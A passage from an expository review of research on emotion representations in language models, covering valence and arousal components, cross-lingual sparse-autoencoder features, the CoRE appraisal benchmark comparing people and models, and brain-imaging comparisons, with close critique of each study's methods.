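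The other 59% of the variance is harder to explain. Some of it is arousal that the second component doesn't capture. Some must come from chance features of the stories, since no set of texts is perfectly balanced. The rest presumably includes the differences between emotion families. Sofroniew and colleagues describe the vectors as organised by global factors such as valence and arousal, along with content specific to each cluster. One could test this by removing the first two components from every vector and clustering again. If the fear words and the anger words still formed separate groups, the difference between them would have to lie in the remaining 59%.

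### The same analysis in Apertus and Gemma

Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (*Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, 2026) repeated the analysis on two much smaller open-weight models, Apertus-8B (Swiss, 32 layers) and Gemma-4-E4B (Google, 42 layers), to test whether the result was specific to Claude. They used the same 171 words and a similar prompt, and had each model write its own set of stories. They then ran both models on both sets, so the effect of the model can be separated from the effect of the stories.

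Each set has only nine stories per emotion, compared with 1,200 for Claude. The stories draw on 100 topics, so the topics differ from one emotion to another. One of the "afraid" stories might be about an eviction notice, for example, and one of the "calm" stories about a neighbour's fence. These differences cancelled out in Claude's stories, but here they add noise to the vectors.

The human ratings came from the NRC lexicon, which covers about 20,000 English words. The table shows the highest correlation across all the layers analysed and the correlation at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, roughly where Sofroniew and colleagues took most of their results. All the figures come from the layer-by-layer values that van der Ben and colleagues published.

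| Model | Stories by | Valence, best layer | Valence, two-thirds depth | Arousal, best layer | Arousal, two-thirds depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Apertus | 0.72 (layer 23) | 0.69 | 0.21 (layer 1) | 0.09 |
| Apertus | Gemma | 0.76 (layer 31) | 0.57 | 0.45 (layer 26) | 0.22 |
| Gemma | Apertus | 0.79 (layer 13) | 0.02 | 0.20 (layer 40) | 0.16 |
| Gemma | Gemma | 0.83 (layer 16) | 0.10 | 0.43 (layer 36) | 0.25 |

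The best valence correlations are close to Claude's 0.81 in all four cases, despite the small number of stories. A strong valence component is therefore not unique to Claude or to Anthropic's training.

The first component's correlation with valence changes in opposite directions across the two models' layers. In Apertus, it is near zero in the first half of the model, rises steeply from about layer 18, and stays high to the end. In Gemma, it is high early on, then drops from 0.83 at layer 16 to 0.14 at layer 17 on Gemma's own stories, and never gets far above 0.2 again.

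Gemma probably keeps the distinction between pleasant and unpleasant emotions from one layer to the next. Van der Ben and colleagues compared the arrangement of the 171 vectors between layers, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical arrangements. The score was at least 0.73 for any two layers, with no break around layer 17. They conclude that Gemma retains the valence information.

The simplest explanation is that valence changes rank among the components. Suppose valence accounts for 20% of the variance at one layer and another difference accounts for 19%. If the other difference grows slightly at the next layer, it becomes the first component and valence becomes the second. The study correlated valence only with the first component, so this swap would look like a collapse in valence. Correlating valence with the second and third components as well would settle whether this happened.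 Until someone does this, the opposite profiles show which difference is largest at each depth, but they are weak evidence about where each model computes valence.

### Choosing the best layer out of many

The figure of 0.83 for Gemma is the best of 40 values. At the depth used for Claude, it would have been 0.10, and the paper would have reported a failure to replicate.

Models distribute processing across layers differently, so a depth that works for Claude may not work for Gemma. This makes it reasonable to test every layer, but choosing the best of many results somewhat inflates the correlation. For about 170 words and a component unrelated to the ratings, the best of 40 independent layers would typically reach a correlation of 0.18 by chance. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the actual chance figure is probably a little lower.

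The valence results and the arousal correlations on Gemma's stories (0.43 and 0.45) are far above this level. The arousal correlations on Apertus's stories (0.20 and 0.21) are hardly evidence of an arousal component, because they are not far above this level and one of them comes from the first layer analysed, where the model has done very little processing.

A fairer procedure would choose the layer using half of the words and compute the correlation on the other half. The number of consecutive layers with a high correlation also helps show how robust the valence component is. Apertus has a valence correlation above 0.6 in 11 consecutive layers on its own stories, while Gemma has one in only four consecutive layers on the Apertus stories. Comparing only the best layers would make Gemma's valence component look more robust.

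### Why the stories affect arousal

Both models show a much clearer arousal component on Gemma's stories than on Apertus's. The difference must come mostly from the texts, because if each model simply showed a clearer component on its own stories, Apertus would have shown the clearer one on Apertus's.

van der Ben and colleagues suggest that Gemma varies the intensity of its stories more and includes more bodily signs of arousal, but they leave the check to future work. Length could also contribute. Apertus's stories average about 215 words and Gemma's about 144, and the method averages the activations over the whole story. If a character's heart races in one sentence, a longer story dilutes that sentence more. Valence would suffer less from this, since a bad event usually colours everything that follows it.

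This result also means that Claude's 0.66 may partly reflect how Claude writes stories and how many it wrote. Running Apertus and Gemma on Claude's stories would show how much of the gap comes from the model. Stories by human authors would be better still.

### Distances between Reddit comments

Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, used human-written Reddit comments from GoEmotions. They tested Google's Gemma-2-9B (older than the Gemma model above), Mistral-7B and Llama-3-70B. Each prompt gave the model a comment and asked it to choose one emotion from a shuffled list. The researchers then averaged the activations over the prompt.

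They then trained a classifier for every pair of emotions to find a flat boundary between the activations for one, such as joy, and those for the other, such as anger. They used its accuracy on comments not used in training as the distance between the two emotions, so the easier two emotions are to tell apart, the further apart they are. The researchers drew a two-dimensional map for each layer from these distances using multidimensional scaling, the method Russell had used on his students' sorts.

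Such a map has no natural orientation or size, so they could not compare it directly with human ratings. They used Procrustes alignment, named after the robber in Greek myth who stretched or trimmed his guests to fit a bed. The procedure is gentler than the name:

1. Shift both maps so that their centres coincide.
2. Rotate the model's map, or flip it over, and enlarge or shrink it as a whole until its points lie as close as possible to the human ones.
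3. Add up the squared distances that remain between matching points, divide by the total squared spread of the human map, and subtract the result from 1.

A score of 1 means the maps have exactly the same shape. The human map came from ANEW, a set of human ratings of English words for valence and arousal. To test each score, Choi and Weber shuffled the emotion labels 2,000 times and repeated the alignment after each shuffle.

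The match was significant in 36 of Gemma-2's 42 layers and in 17 of Mistral's 32, including the last 14. In Llama it was significant in 34 of 80 layers, mostly late ones. At the 5% level, chance alone would produce about two significant layers in each of the smaller models and four in Llama. The alignment is clearly real, but the significant layers are not independent evidence for it, because each layer works on the output of the one before.

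A model can score well without representing arousal. In an invented human map with valence as the first coordinate and arousal as the second, excitement is at (2, 1), contentment at (2, −1), fear at (−2, 1) and sadness at (−2, −1). The squared valence values add up to 16 and the squared arousal values to 4, for a total spread of 20. A model that represents only valence puts excitement and contentment at one point, and fear and sadness at another. After alignment, it reproduces 16 of the 20 units of spread, for a score of 0.80. Human ratings of emotion words usually vary more in valence than in arousal, so valence also has more influence on real scores.

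The choice of emotions makes this problem worse. The study kept only emotions for which the model had labelled at least 100 comments correctly, which left 20 for Gemma-2 and 16 for Mistral before any matching with ANEW. ANEW covers only 17 of the 28 GoEmotions labels. GoEmotions has no label for calm, boredom or tiredness, and the nearest, "relief", had too few correct answers in all three models. The low end of the arousal scale is therefore almost empty apart from "neutral".

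### A V shape and a spread-out space

The maps are roughly V-shaped, with "neutral" at the point and the positive and negative emotions along the two arms. Choi and Weber connect this shape with the V that psychologists often find in ratings, where strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant items are the most arousing.

However, the distance measure can produce a V without any arousal. Suppose a model arranges sadness, neutral and joy along a straight line of valence, and a classifier separates sadness from neutral, and neutral from joy, with 90% accuracy. If these distances added up, sadness and joy would be 1.80 apart, but accuracy can't exceed 1, so the classifier might score 0.99. On a flat map, distances of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.99 form a triangle, so the straight line becomes a V with neutral at its point.

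Choi and Weber also measured distance by cosine similarity between average activations and again found significant alignment with ANEW, so the alignment does not depend on the classifiers. The V is less certain. A better test of it would use a word list with many calm and pleasant emotions, which should fall close to the neutral point if the V is real.

The limit on accuracy may also explain why the variance is so widely spread. Choi and Weber report the participation ratio, which is 1 if a single direction holds all the variance and 10 if ten directions share it equally. For Gemma-2 the ratio is about 17. With 20 emotions the maximum is 19, which would require all the emotions to be equally far apart. Gemma-2's classifiers averaged over 90% accuracy at every layer, so most pairs were almost equally far apart. In Mistral, where accuracy was lower and more varied, the ratio was 9 to 14 out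 of a possible 15.

Claude's vectors are much more concentrated. Shares of 26% and 15% imply a ratio of at most about 11, out of a possible 170 for 171 words. The difference seems more likely to come from the two ways of measuring distance than from the models.

Although Gemma-2's space is spread out, Choi and Weber found that in 16 of its 42 layers, the largest direction was unusually large compared with the next. They take this as a sign of a dominant axis resembling valence, but they found no fixed number of dimensions beyond it.

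### Which texts and models count

The maps use only the few comments that the model labelled correctly. Accuracy was 13.7% for Mistral, 19.4% for Gemma-2 and 21.3% for Llama-3-70B. These comments are likely to be clear examples of their emotions, so the groups are tidier than they would be in ordinary text.

The models' activations for comments they misclassified tended to lie near the boundary between the emotion the annotators chose and the one the model chose. A map that included these comments would have less distinct groups, but it might better show how the models represent mixed or ambiguous feelings.

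Choi and Weber also tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B but excluded them because neither labelled enough comments correctly. Their conclusion therefore applies only to models that pass a basic test of emotion recognition. The excluded models' activations might still have been informative, because a model may represent an emotion and still fail to choose the right word from a list of 28.

The researchers checked that Llama-3-70B uses at least one of these directions. They steered the model along the line between anger and joy while it wrote single sentences, and three people rated the tone of 80 of these sentences from 1 to 10. Sentences steered towards joy averaged 7.3 and those steered towards anger averaged 1.1. The angry sentences were mostly unintelligible, and about 40% of their recognisable words were expletives. Joy and anger are both high in arousal, so the experiment is evidence only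 about valence.

Sun and colleagues, whose study Choi and Weber summarise, examined arousal more directly. In one Llama and two Qwen models, they used regression to find the combinations of components that best served as valence and arousal axes, instead of taking the components in order of size. The emotions formed a layout like Russell's circle, and steering along each axis changed the generated text in the expected direction. This suggests that arousal is present in models where PCA might not isolate it. However, fitted axes are easier to obtain than axes that appear without fitting, so the match with human ratings is stronger evidence if the researchers test it on words they did not use for the fitting.

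### Features shared by English and Chinese

All the results so far concern English. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used sparse autoencoders to compare English and Chinese words in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B.

The individual numbers in an activation are difficult to interpret because each one responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of many thousands. Researchers train it so that this sum comes close to the original activation. Each feature then often corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a tone.

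Wu and colleagues started with 26 of Cowen and Keltner's 27 categories, leaving out sexual desire. (Their list has "entrapment" where Cowen and Keltner have "entrancement", perhaps a typo.) For each category, they took words that people associate with its name, such as "joyful" for "joy", and kept up to ten whose features were most similar to those of the name. They then pooled the features these words activated across all the categories to form the "emotion space" for that language.

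This space is not very selective. In one of the main analyses of Gemma-2, it contains 8,249 of the autoencoder's 16,384 available features for English and 7,947 for Chinese. Emotion is unlikely to account for half of the autoencoder's features. Many of the features in the space probably respond to grammar, or to the input being a single word.

The researchers then compressed the features of several thousand words into a three-dimensional map. All three dimensions correlated significantly with both valence and arousal in both languages. But the researchers also gave the mapping program each word's emotion category, which it used to keep words from the same category together. Since "joy" words are all pleasant and "horror" words are all unpleasant, a map that groups words by category will usually show some relation to valence and arousal. With over 7,000 rated English words, a correlation of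 only about 0.05 would be significant at the level they report. The map therefore shows that the features contain enough information to separate the categories, but not that valence and arousal organise the features without category labels, as PCA showed for Claude.

Their second analysis is stronger because its predictions did not use the category labels. They trained a model built from decision trees to predict people's ratings of 13,915 English and 11,310 Chinese words from the words' features, then tested it on unseen words. Features in both the English and the Chinese emotion spaces predicted the ratings about as well as the full dictionary did. Features outside both spaces did significantly worse.

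The comparison with the outside features is not quite fair. By definition, none of the few hundred common words used to build the emotion spaces activated them, so many may rarely respond to single words of any kind. Features chosen using everyday unemotional words would have been a better control.

A predictor trained on English ratings could also estimate the ratings of Chinese words, and vice versa, though less accurately than within one language. This is good evidence that the models represent some emotional meaning in a form common to both languages. Valence was easier to predict than arousal in every comparison.

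In a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Reichman and colleagues extend the result to more languages, reporting a low-dimensional emotion space shared across five. This makes it less likely that the structure is an accident of English vocabulary. It doesn't show that the structure matches that of human emotion, since a model could use the same non-human arrangement for every language.

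### Why arousal is harder to recover

Valence appears in all of these studies, even though their models, texts and methods differ greatly. One probable reason is that valence affects so much of a text. A story about a lost job and a story about a promotion have different events, dialogue and endings. Arousal is more a matter of degree, and may depend on a few details such as a racing heart or a raised voice. It would then account for less of the variance in the activations, and PCA would be more likely to mix it with other differences or fail to separate it from the noise in a small set of stories.

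Wu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's judgements of arousal varied more than their judgements of valence, both between individuals and between languages. If people agree less about how arousing a word is, even a perfect model would correlate less with their average rating. A low correlation for arousal is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an arousal dimension, particularly when the same model can rate words for arousal almost exactly as people do.

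### Fear and anger on two axes

Even a perfect match on valence and arousal would not settle the main question about emotion families, because fear and anger are close together on both axes. Swapping all of a model's fear words with its anger words would barely change its correlations with the human ratings, even though "terrified" would then be in the anger family.

The evidence that Claude distinguishes fear from anger comes from the clusters. Its first two components may also separate them to some extent, since fear is at one end of the first and anger is at one end of the second. This would differ from Russell's circle, where the two are neighbours, so components closer to the human axes could match the human emotion families less well.

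Dominance could connect the two kinds of result, because people usually rate anger high on it and fear low. The human norms used for Claude and the lexicon used for Apertus and Gemma both include dominance ratings, but Sofroniew and colleagues and van der Ben and colleagues report correlations only for valence and arousal. Comparing the third and later components with the dominance ratings would test whether the models separate fear from anger along a scale that people also use, and would need no new stories or human participants.

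## The same questions put to people and to models

Researchers can't extract emotion vectors from people as they do from Claude, so some studies give people and models the same questions instead.

### Ratings of single words and pictures

In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025) repeated several published rating studies with five models in place of the human participants. The models rated words from ANEW (the list that Choi and Weber used for their maps) and pictures from two public collections. Each model completed every task 20 times, with some randomness in its answers, to imitate a group of 20 participants.

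OpenAI's GPT-4o generally came closest to the human ratings. Its average ratings correlated with people's at 0.89 for valence and 0.81 for arousal on one of the picture sets, and at 0.90 and 0.79 on the ANEW words. People had also rated how strongly each of these words expressed happiness, anger, sadness, fear and disgust, and GPT-4o's correlations on these five scales were between 0.89 and 0.93.

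Ogg and colleagues conclude that the models match people better on five categories than on two dimensions. But GPT-4o's 0.90 for valence is within the range of its results on the five category scales, so its lower result for the dimensions comes entirely from arousal. The category scales also overlap with valence. People rate a word like "funeral" low for happiness and high for sadness, so a model that rated words only by how unpleasant they are would do fairly well on all five scales. A better test of the categories would be whether a model can identify which unpleasant words people rate higher for anger than for fear.

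The models' answers varied less than people's on every rating scale. This is unsurprising, because 20 runs of one model are more like one person answering 20 times than like 20 people. The models, like Claude, may also have seen the published human ratings in training.

*Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025) compared models' word ratings with another set of human ratings, the Glasgow norms. Agreement was generally better for valence and arousal than for dominance, the scale that separates anger from fear.

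### Seventeen questions about 270 situations

An average rating for a word shows where the emotion lies on a scale, but not how much it varies from one situation to another. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), a Penn State study last revised in autumn 2026, measures this variation. It uses the appraisal questions from Smith and Ellsworth's 1985 study and their 15 emotions: anger, frustration, contempt, disgust, fear, sadness, guilt, shame, boredom, surprise, challenge, interest, hope, pride and happiness. The list has no word for love, so the study doesn't test that family.

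The researchers started with situations that Smith and Ellsworth's participants had described, and GPT-4o wrote more in the same style. Eight student raters then checked that each situation suited its emotion, and members of the team edited the rest. The resulting benchmark, CoRE, has 270 everyday situations, with 14 to 25 for each emotion.

Each item asks the reader to imagine having recently been in the situation and tells them which emotion they felt. Seventeen questions follow, each with an 11-point scale, covering pleasantness, attention, certainty, control, obstacles, fairness, responsibility and effort, usually with two questions on each. For example, one question asks how responsible the reader felt for the events, and another asks how responsible someone or something else was.

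Earlier data sets were less suitable for this comparison. In most of them, people judged how somebody else would appraise a situation. In others, they appraised their own memories, so no two people rated the same event. In CoRE, several people and every model rate the same situations from a first-person point of view.

The researchers recruited 72 people in the United States, and each rated 30 situations. They excluded anyone who failed an attention check or skipped too many items, which left 41 people and an average of 3.7 ratings per situation. The eight models came from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and ranged from the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 to newer systems such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Each model answered each question once, in a separate prompt.

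### The Wasserstein-2 distance

The 17 answers to one situation can serve as the coordinates of a point, so the situations for anger form one cloud of points and those for fear another. The study compares clouds with the Wasserstein-2 distance. For two clouds of equal size, the calculation has two steps:

1. Pair every point in one cloud with a point in the other, choosing the pairing that makes the average squared distance as small as possible.
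2. Take the square root of that average.

Suppose a model answers one question about two situations for each emotion, giving ratings of 2 and 3 for one emotion and 8 and 9 for another. The best pairing is 2 with 8 and 3 with 9. Both gaps are 6, so the distance between the emotions is 6. To measure the spread within an emotion, the researchers split its situations into two random halves and calculate the distance between the halves. Here each half is a single rating, so the distance within each emotion is 1.

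If a person gives 2 and 6 for the first emotion and 5 and 9 for the second, the distance between the emotions is 3 and the distance within each is 4. The distance between emotions uses the pairing with the smallest distance, which here is 2 with 5 and 6 with 9. (Pairing 2 with 9 and 6 with 5 would give √((49 + 1)/2) = 5.) The ratio of between to within is 6 for the model and 0.75 for the person. A higher ratio means the answers are more categorical.

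For the real data, the researchers averaged the distance between emotions over all 105 pairs and the distance within an emotion over 30 random splits. If the emotion labels were assigned at random, the ratio would be close to 1.

| | Between emotions | Within an emotion | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.65 | 3.60 | 1.29 |
| QwQ 32B (lowest ratio among the models) | 5.31 | 2.80 | 1.90 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (highest ratio) | 5.44 | 2.15 | 2.53 |

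All eight models put different emotions 14–17% further apart than people did, and situations for the same emotion 22–40% closer together. So the models differ from people mostly in treating different cases of the same emotion, such as anger, as more alike.

The two differences are not independent findings, because the researchers rescaled the answers before measuring distances. The rescaling gave each question the same total variance for people and for every model, so if less of that variance lies within emotions, more of it has to lie between them.

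### Shared structure, finer distinctions

*Too Categorical to be Human* also reports a good deal of agreement between people and models. The first principal component was based on pleasantness and enjoyment for both. For people, pairs of emotions with opposite valence were about 1.45 times as far apart as pairs with the same valence, compared with 1.39 to 1.51 times for the models.

People and models differed on the second component. It mainly reflected effort in people, which Smith and Ellsworth linked to arousal, but in the models it reflected responsibility, meaning whether oneself or someone else had caused the situation. In appraisal theory, responsibility separates anger from guilt, so in this respect the models follow the theory more closely than the participants do. The result also fits the weak arousal components in model activations, though a dimension can still be present if it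 comes third or fourth.

To test how well the ratings identify an emotion, the researchers trained a classifier to name the emotion from the 17 ratings of one situation. They scored it by macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each emotion, then averages the 15 emotions with equal weight. Guessing would score about 0.07. The classifier scored 0.26 on the human ratings and between 0.63 and 0.80 on the models' ratings.

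Another classifier had to tell two emotions apart at a time, using individual people's ratings instead of averages. The table gives its accuracy for six of the 105 pairs. Guessing would score 0.50.

| Pair | People | Eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Anger and happiness | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Anger and guilt | 0.77 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Anger and fear | 0.66 | 0.89–0.97 |
| Guilt and shame | 0.55 | 0.56–0.85 |
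| Happiness and pride | 0.54 | 0.71–0.88 |
| Anger and frustration | 0.51 | 0.79–0.93 |

The last three pairs are the hardest of the six for both people and models, and each lies within one of Shaver's families. People's ratings barely distinguish these pairs, but they do separate anger from fear and from guilt, which Shaver put in the sadness family. The match with Shaver's families is imperfect, since people's ratings also do not separate frustration from sadness (0.51). Still, it suggests that people's answers can reflect the broad families even when the score over 15 emotions is low. For instance, half the disgust situations were classified as contempt, which belongs to the same subgroup in Shaver's tree. Grouping the 15 emotions into families and repeating the analysis would show how much of the gap remains.

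For six of the eight models, the question about certainty was among the three most useful for telling anger from fear, as appraisal theory predicts. For people, the three most useful questions were about feeling cheated, needing to exert oneself, and pleasantness.

The researchers also asked people and models directly which questions best distinguish a pair of emotions. The models' answers agreed moderately with the differences in their own ratings, with average rank correlations from 0.24 to 0.55. For people, the correlation was 0.06, indistinguishable from zero. People may lack insight into their own judgements, as the researchers suggest. But each person rated only about two situations per emotion, so the study gives little information about any individual's pattern of ratings.

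### Disagreement between raters

The main objection to these results is that the human data are noisy. Suppose three people who readily blame others rate one anger situation, and three who tend to blame themselves rate another. The two situations will get different ratings for responsibility even if each of the six people would have rated both the same. This widens the human cloud for anger. A model rates all 270 situations itself, so differences between raters don't widen its clouds.

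The human ratings are quite noisy. Each participant had to make 510 ratings, and the median session in a pilot took an hour, or about seven seconds per rating. The researchers estimated the reliability of the averaged ratings at 0.44, where 1 means a new group of raters would give identical averages. So about 56% of the variation in the human averages comes from who happened to rate each situation.

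They reply that the disagreement is largely systematic. A participant's differences from the other raters in one half of their situations correlated at 0.66 with their differences in the other half. This is good evidence that people answered seriously, but it does not answer the objection. The study is meant to measure how an emotion varies across situations, and if two situations are each rated by a different person, a stable difference between those people will still make the situations look different.

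In one of two controls, the researchers recalculated the human ratio with fewer raters per situation. It was 1.09 with one rater, 1.18 with two and 1.29 with all of them. They then fitted a line to these results and extended it to an unlimited number of raters, which gave 1.39, still well below the models' 1.90 to 2.53.

That estimate is probably too low. The line assumes that the squared distance within emotions falls in proportion to the noise, but the published distances fall faster as the number of raters grows. This is expected if the researchers rescaled the ratings to the same total variance each time, as they did in their main analysis. In a new calculation from the published figures, curves that allow for the rescaling fit better than the line. Depending on the curve, the noise-free human ratio is anywhere from about 1.5 to above 2.5. The upper part of that range overlaps with the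 models' ratios, so groups of about four raters are too small to settle the question.

In the other control, the researchers added random noise to the models' ratings, matching the estimated error in each human average.

| | People | Models | Models with added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of between to within | 1.29 | 1.90–2.53 | 1.51–1.80 |
| Macro-F1 for naming the emotion | 0.26 | 0.63–0.80 | 0.52–0.69 |

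Every model still put emotions further apart than people did. Seven of the eight also had significantly smaller distances within emotions in all five repetitions, and QwQ 32B did in three. This is the best evidence that noise explains only part of the difference, though it explains a lot. The average gap in the ratio shrinks by about 60%, and the gap in macro-F1 by about 27%.

Even this control may be too lenient, because it matches the amount of noise in rating points. After rescaling, how much the noise blurs the categories depends on its share of the total variation. In the human averages, that share is about 56%. If a model's own ratings vary as much as those averages do, the same amount of added noise would make up only 0.56/1.56, or 36%, of the new total, so the model's data would still be much less noisy than the human data.

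A stricter control would add noise until two noisy copies of a model's ratings agreed no better than two groups of human raters do. Researchers could also imitate the human averages without new data by averaging the answers of three or four of the eight models, chosen at random for each situation. The most convincing test would have a few people rate every situation for an emotion, so that each person's cloud could be compared with a model's.

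Some real difference may well remain after such tests, which would be consistent with Barrett's view that episodes of the same emotion vary widely. But the difference is smaller than the headline figures indicate, and the existing controls do not show by how much.

### Agreement among the models

The researchers next asked whether models resemble one another more than people do. They randomly divided the participants into eight groups of about five and measured the distance between two groups' clouds for the same emotion. The average distance was 4.14 between two groups and 2.37 between two models.

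Noise affects this comparison even more, because a group of five people had usually rated only six or seven of an emotion's situations, and most of those had only one rater. Adding noise to the models raised the distance between them from 2.37 to 3.76. Small clouds tend to be further apart by chance, so in a separate check the researchers reduced the models' clouds to the same number of situations as the human ones, which raised the distance by 0.39. In both checks, the models remained closer together than the human groups on all 15 emotions.

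But the researchers did not report a test that applied both corrections together. If the two increases add up, the distance between models becomes 4.15, about the same as between the human groups. The combined increase may not be exactly that sum, but the claim that models converge more than people needs this test.

It is much clearer that the models agree closely with each other. When the researchers ranked the 17 questions by their scores for each emotion, agreement among the eight models was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1. Models from the same company did not agree significantly more than models from different companies. The researchers suggest that similar pretraining data may be responsible.

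All of these comparisons average over people, so they leave out differences between individuals. *CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026) studied those differences directly. The researchers collected 1,000 people's accounts of recent emotional events, and had five other people read each of 500 accounts and rate how the writer would have appraised the event. They tried to reproduce the spread of the five readers' ratings with six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. To do this, they sampled repeated answers, gave the models descriptions of the readers' backgrounds and personalities, or supplied written reasoning about the event. The stronger models matched or beat human readers on some prediction tasks, but Sun and colleagues conclude that current models do not capture how people differ. A model that is close to the average person can therefore still be a poor substitute for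 a group of people.

### Naming the emotion in the question

The researchers told every person and model in the main CoRE experiment which emotion to imagine, so that differences between situations would not come from people reading them as different emotions. But if the prompt names guilt, a model can answer that it felt responsible from the meaning of the word, whatever the situation. Its answers for different guilt situations will then be very similar.

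To check this, the researchers removed the emotion's name from the models' prompts. The ratios fell to between 1.47 and 2.01, still above the human figure of about 1.31 for the same comparison. On average, the gap between the models and people shrank by more than half. Naming the emotion therefore accounts for much, but not all, of the models' sharpness.

Without the label, a model may also read the situation as a different emotion. The researchers had asked the models to state in a sentence what they would feel, and they had another model, GPT-OSS 120B, assign these statements to one of the 15 emotions. On average, 47% of the assignments differed from the intended emotion. The mismatches followed a pattern:

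- The judge recovered pride, sadness, guilt, fear, disgust and frustration in at least three quarters of their situations.
- It recovered anger in at most 36% of cases, depending on the model, and challenge in at most 12%.
- It never recovered contempt.
- Frustration was the most common wrong answer for every model.

The 47% mismatch rate is not an error rate, because many situations that make people angry are also frustrating, and Shaver's students put the two words in the same family. The judge had to choose a single emotion and saw only the models' statements, so a statement that mentioned both anger and frustration could count as wrong. The student raters had checked whether each situation suited its intended emotion, which is easier than naming the emotion without help. Nobody gave people the unlabelled situations, so the human mismatch rate is unknown.

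The researchers then kept only the situations that a model had read as intended. On these, the models' ratios were 1.51 to 1.85, and the human ratios for the same situations were 1.24 to 1.33, so misreadings do not explain the remaining gap. But the people had seen the emotion's name and the models had not, and the models' ratings had no added noise. Removing the label would probably make people's answers less categorical too. A fair comparison would give a new group of participants the unlabelled version and score their answers the same way.

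### Personas and points of view

The researchers also asked models how another person would appraise the situation, which made the models' categories even sharper. Several models also rated unpleasant situations as less effortful or less unpleasant than they did in the first person. Most of the earlier human data sets use this third-person point of view, so their results may not apply to how people judge their own situations.

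Telling the models that they were from the United States, Mexico, Nigeria, Denmark or Japan made almost no difference, whereas Okawa and colleagues found that Llama's emotion trees changed under different personas. One possible reason is that Okawa and colleagues let the model choose the emotion word, but CoRE named the emotion. A persona might affect which emotion a model identifies in a situation without affecting how it describes a named emotion.

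Personality had a larger effect. The researchers described the reader as high or low on each of five standard traits, such as agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and distress). This lowered the ratio in all eight models, mainly by increasing the variation within emotions. For QwQ 32B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that variation was no longer significantly smaller than people's.

Despite the extra variation, the ratings moved further from people's in 81% of the combinations of model and personality, and low agreeableness moved them furthest. A prompt can therefore make a model's answers vary more without making them vary as people's do, so a better ratio alone is not evidence that the model matches people better.

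### Through the training stages of Olmo 3

Most developers publish only finished models, so outsiders cannot see when a pattern appeared during training. Olmo 3 is an exception, and the researchers tested six versions of its 7-billion-parameter model. These versions cover pretraining, midtraining (further training with a lot of reasoning-related text), a stage that extends how much text the model can handle, and three stages of post-training.

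A model that has not yet learned to follow instructions may continue the questionnaire instead of answering it. The researchers therefore used the rating that the model gave the highest probability, even if it would have written something else.

After pretraining, the model's distances within and between emotions were both already smaller than people's. The distance between emotions changed most after midtraining. Post-training had little further effect on either distance, but it made the model put more of its probability on a single rating.

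The researchers conclude that the uniformity within emotions may come from learning to predict web text. This fits Sofroniew and colleagues' view that Claude's emotion concepts come largely from pretraining. But an early model that gives nearly the same rating to everything would also produce small distances both within and between emotions. The change after midtraining might then reflect the model learning to answer the questions at all. Testing whether the pretrained version can predict the average human ratings would help separate these explanations. Results from one small model also can't show whether the larger models in the main experiment developed the same way.

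## Comparisons with brain recordings and responses to video

Nearly all the human standards so far depend on words, and words may not group emotions in the same way that emotional responses are organised. English speakers use "fear" for both dread of an exam and alarm at a snake underfoot, but the brain may respond to the two differently. Some researchers have therefore compared models with the brain activity of people watching emotional videos.

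### Comparing tables of similarities

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels. No voxel corresponds to a particular number in a model's activations, so researchers can't compare the two directly. In representational similarity analysis, they instead make two tables, one for the brain and one for the model, of the distances between responses to each pair of stimuli. They then correlate the two tables, as in the comparisons of word taxonomies.

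Here is an invented example with four video clips. The brain column is 1 minus the correlation between two clips' patterns of voxel activity. The ratings column is 1 minus the cosine similarity of two clips' emotion ratings.

| Pair of clips | Brain region | Emotion ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Puppy and kitten | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Snake and spider | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Kitten and snake | 0.6 | 0.85 |
| Puppy and snake | 0.7 | 0.7 |
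| Kitten and spider | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Puppy and spider | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Researchers often correlate the ranks instead of the values, because the two columns have different units. The rank correlation here is 0.71.

A program that detects only whether an animal is furry would give a difference of 0 to the first two pairs and 1 to the other four. Its rank correlation with the brain region would be 0.83, higher than that of the emotion ratings, although it uses no information about emotion.

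The best remedy is to choose stimuli in which emotion and content vary separately. *Abstract Representations of Emotions Perceived From the Face, Body, and Whole-Person Expressions* describes such a design. Participants saw anger, fear and happiness expressed by faces, bodies and whole people. The researchers then looked for brain regions in which an angry face and an angry body produced similar activity patterns, which would exclude a region that responds only to the sight of a face.

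### A vision network and the visual cortex

An early machine comparison used an image network, EmoNet, rather than a language model. Kragel, Reddan and colleagues built EmoNet to sort images into emotion categories (*Emotion schemas are embedded in the human visual system*, 2019). They adapted it from AlexNet, an existing network for recognising objects, according to University of Colorado Boulder's *computer system knows how you feel* (2019).

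The preprint *Emotion Schemas are Embedded in the Human Visual System* reports that EmoNet sorted images accurately into 11 categories and was tested on over 25,000 images and movies. It also reports two fMRI studies in which activity in the visual cortex reflected EmoNet's output. Kragel and colleagues also released 20 emotion models for the occipital lobe, the visual region at the back of the brain. According to *Occipital-temporal cortical tuning to semantic and affective features of natural images*, responses in the occipital lobe separated the categories better than responses elsewhere in the cortex. EmoNet's output also predicted people's valence and arousal ratings for another set of images.

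EmoNet is now mainly of historical interest. It was trained to produce emotion categories, so it cannot show whether a network would develop them without being trained to. But it did show that an image's visible content carries a lot of information about its emotion category, which makes content hard to rule out as an explanation in later studies.

### Categories and dimensions in the brain

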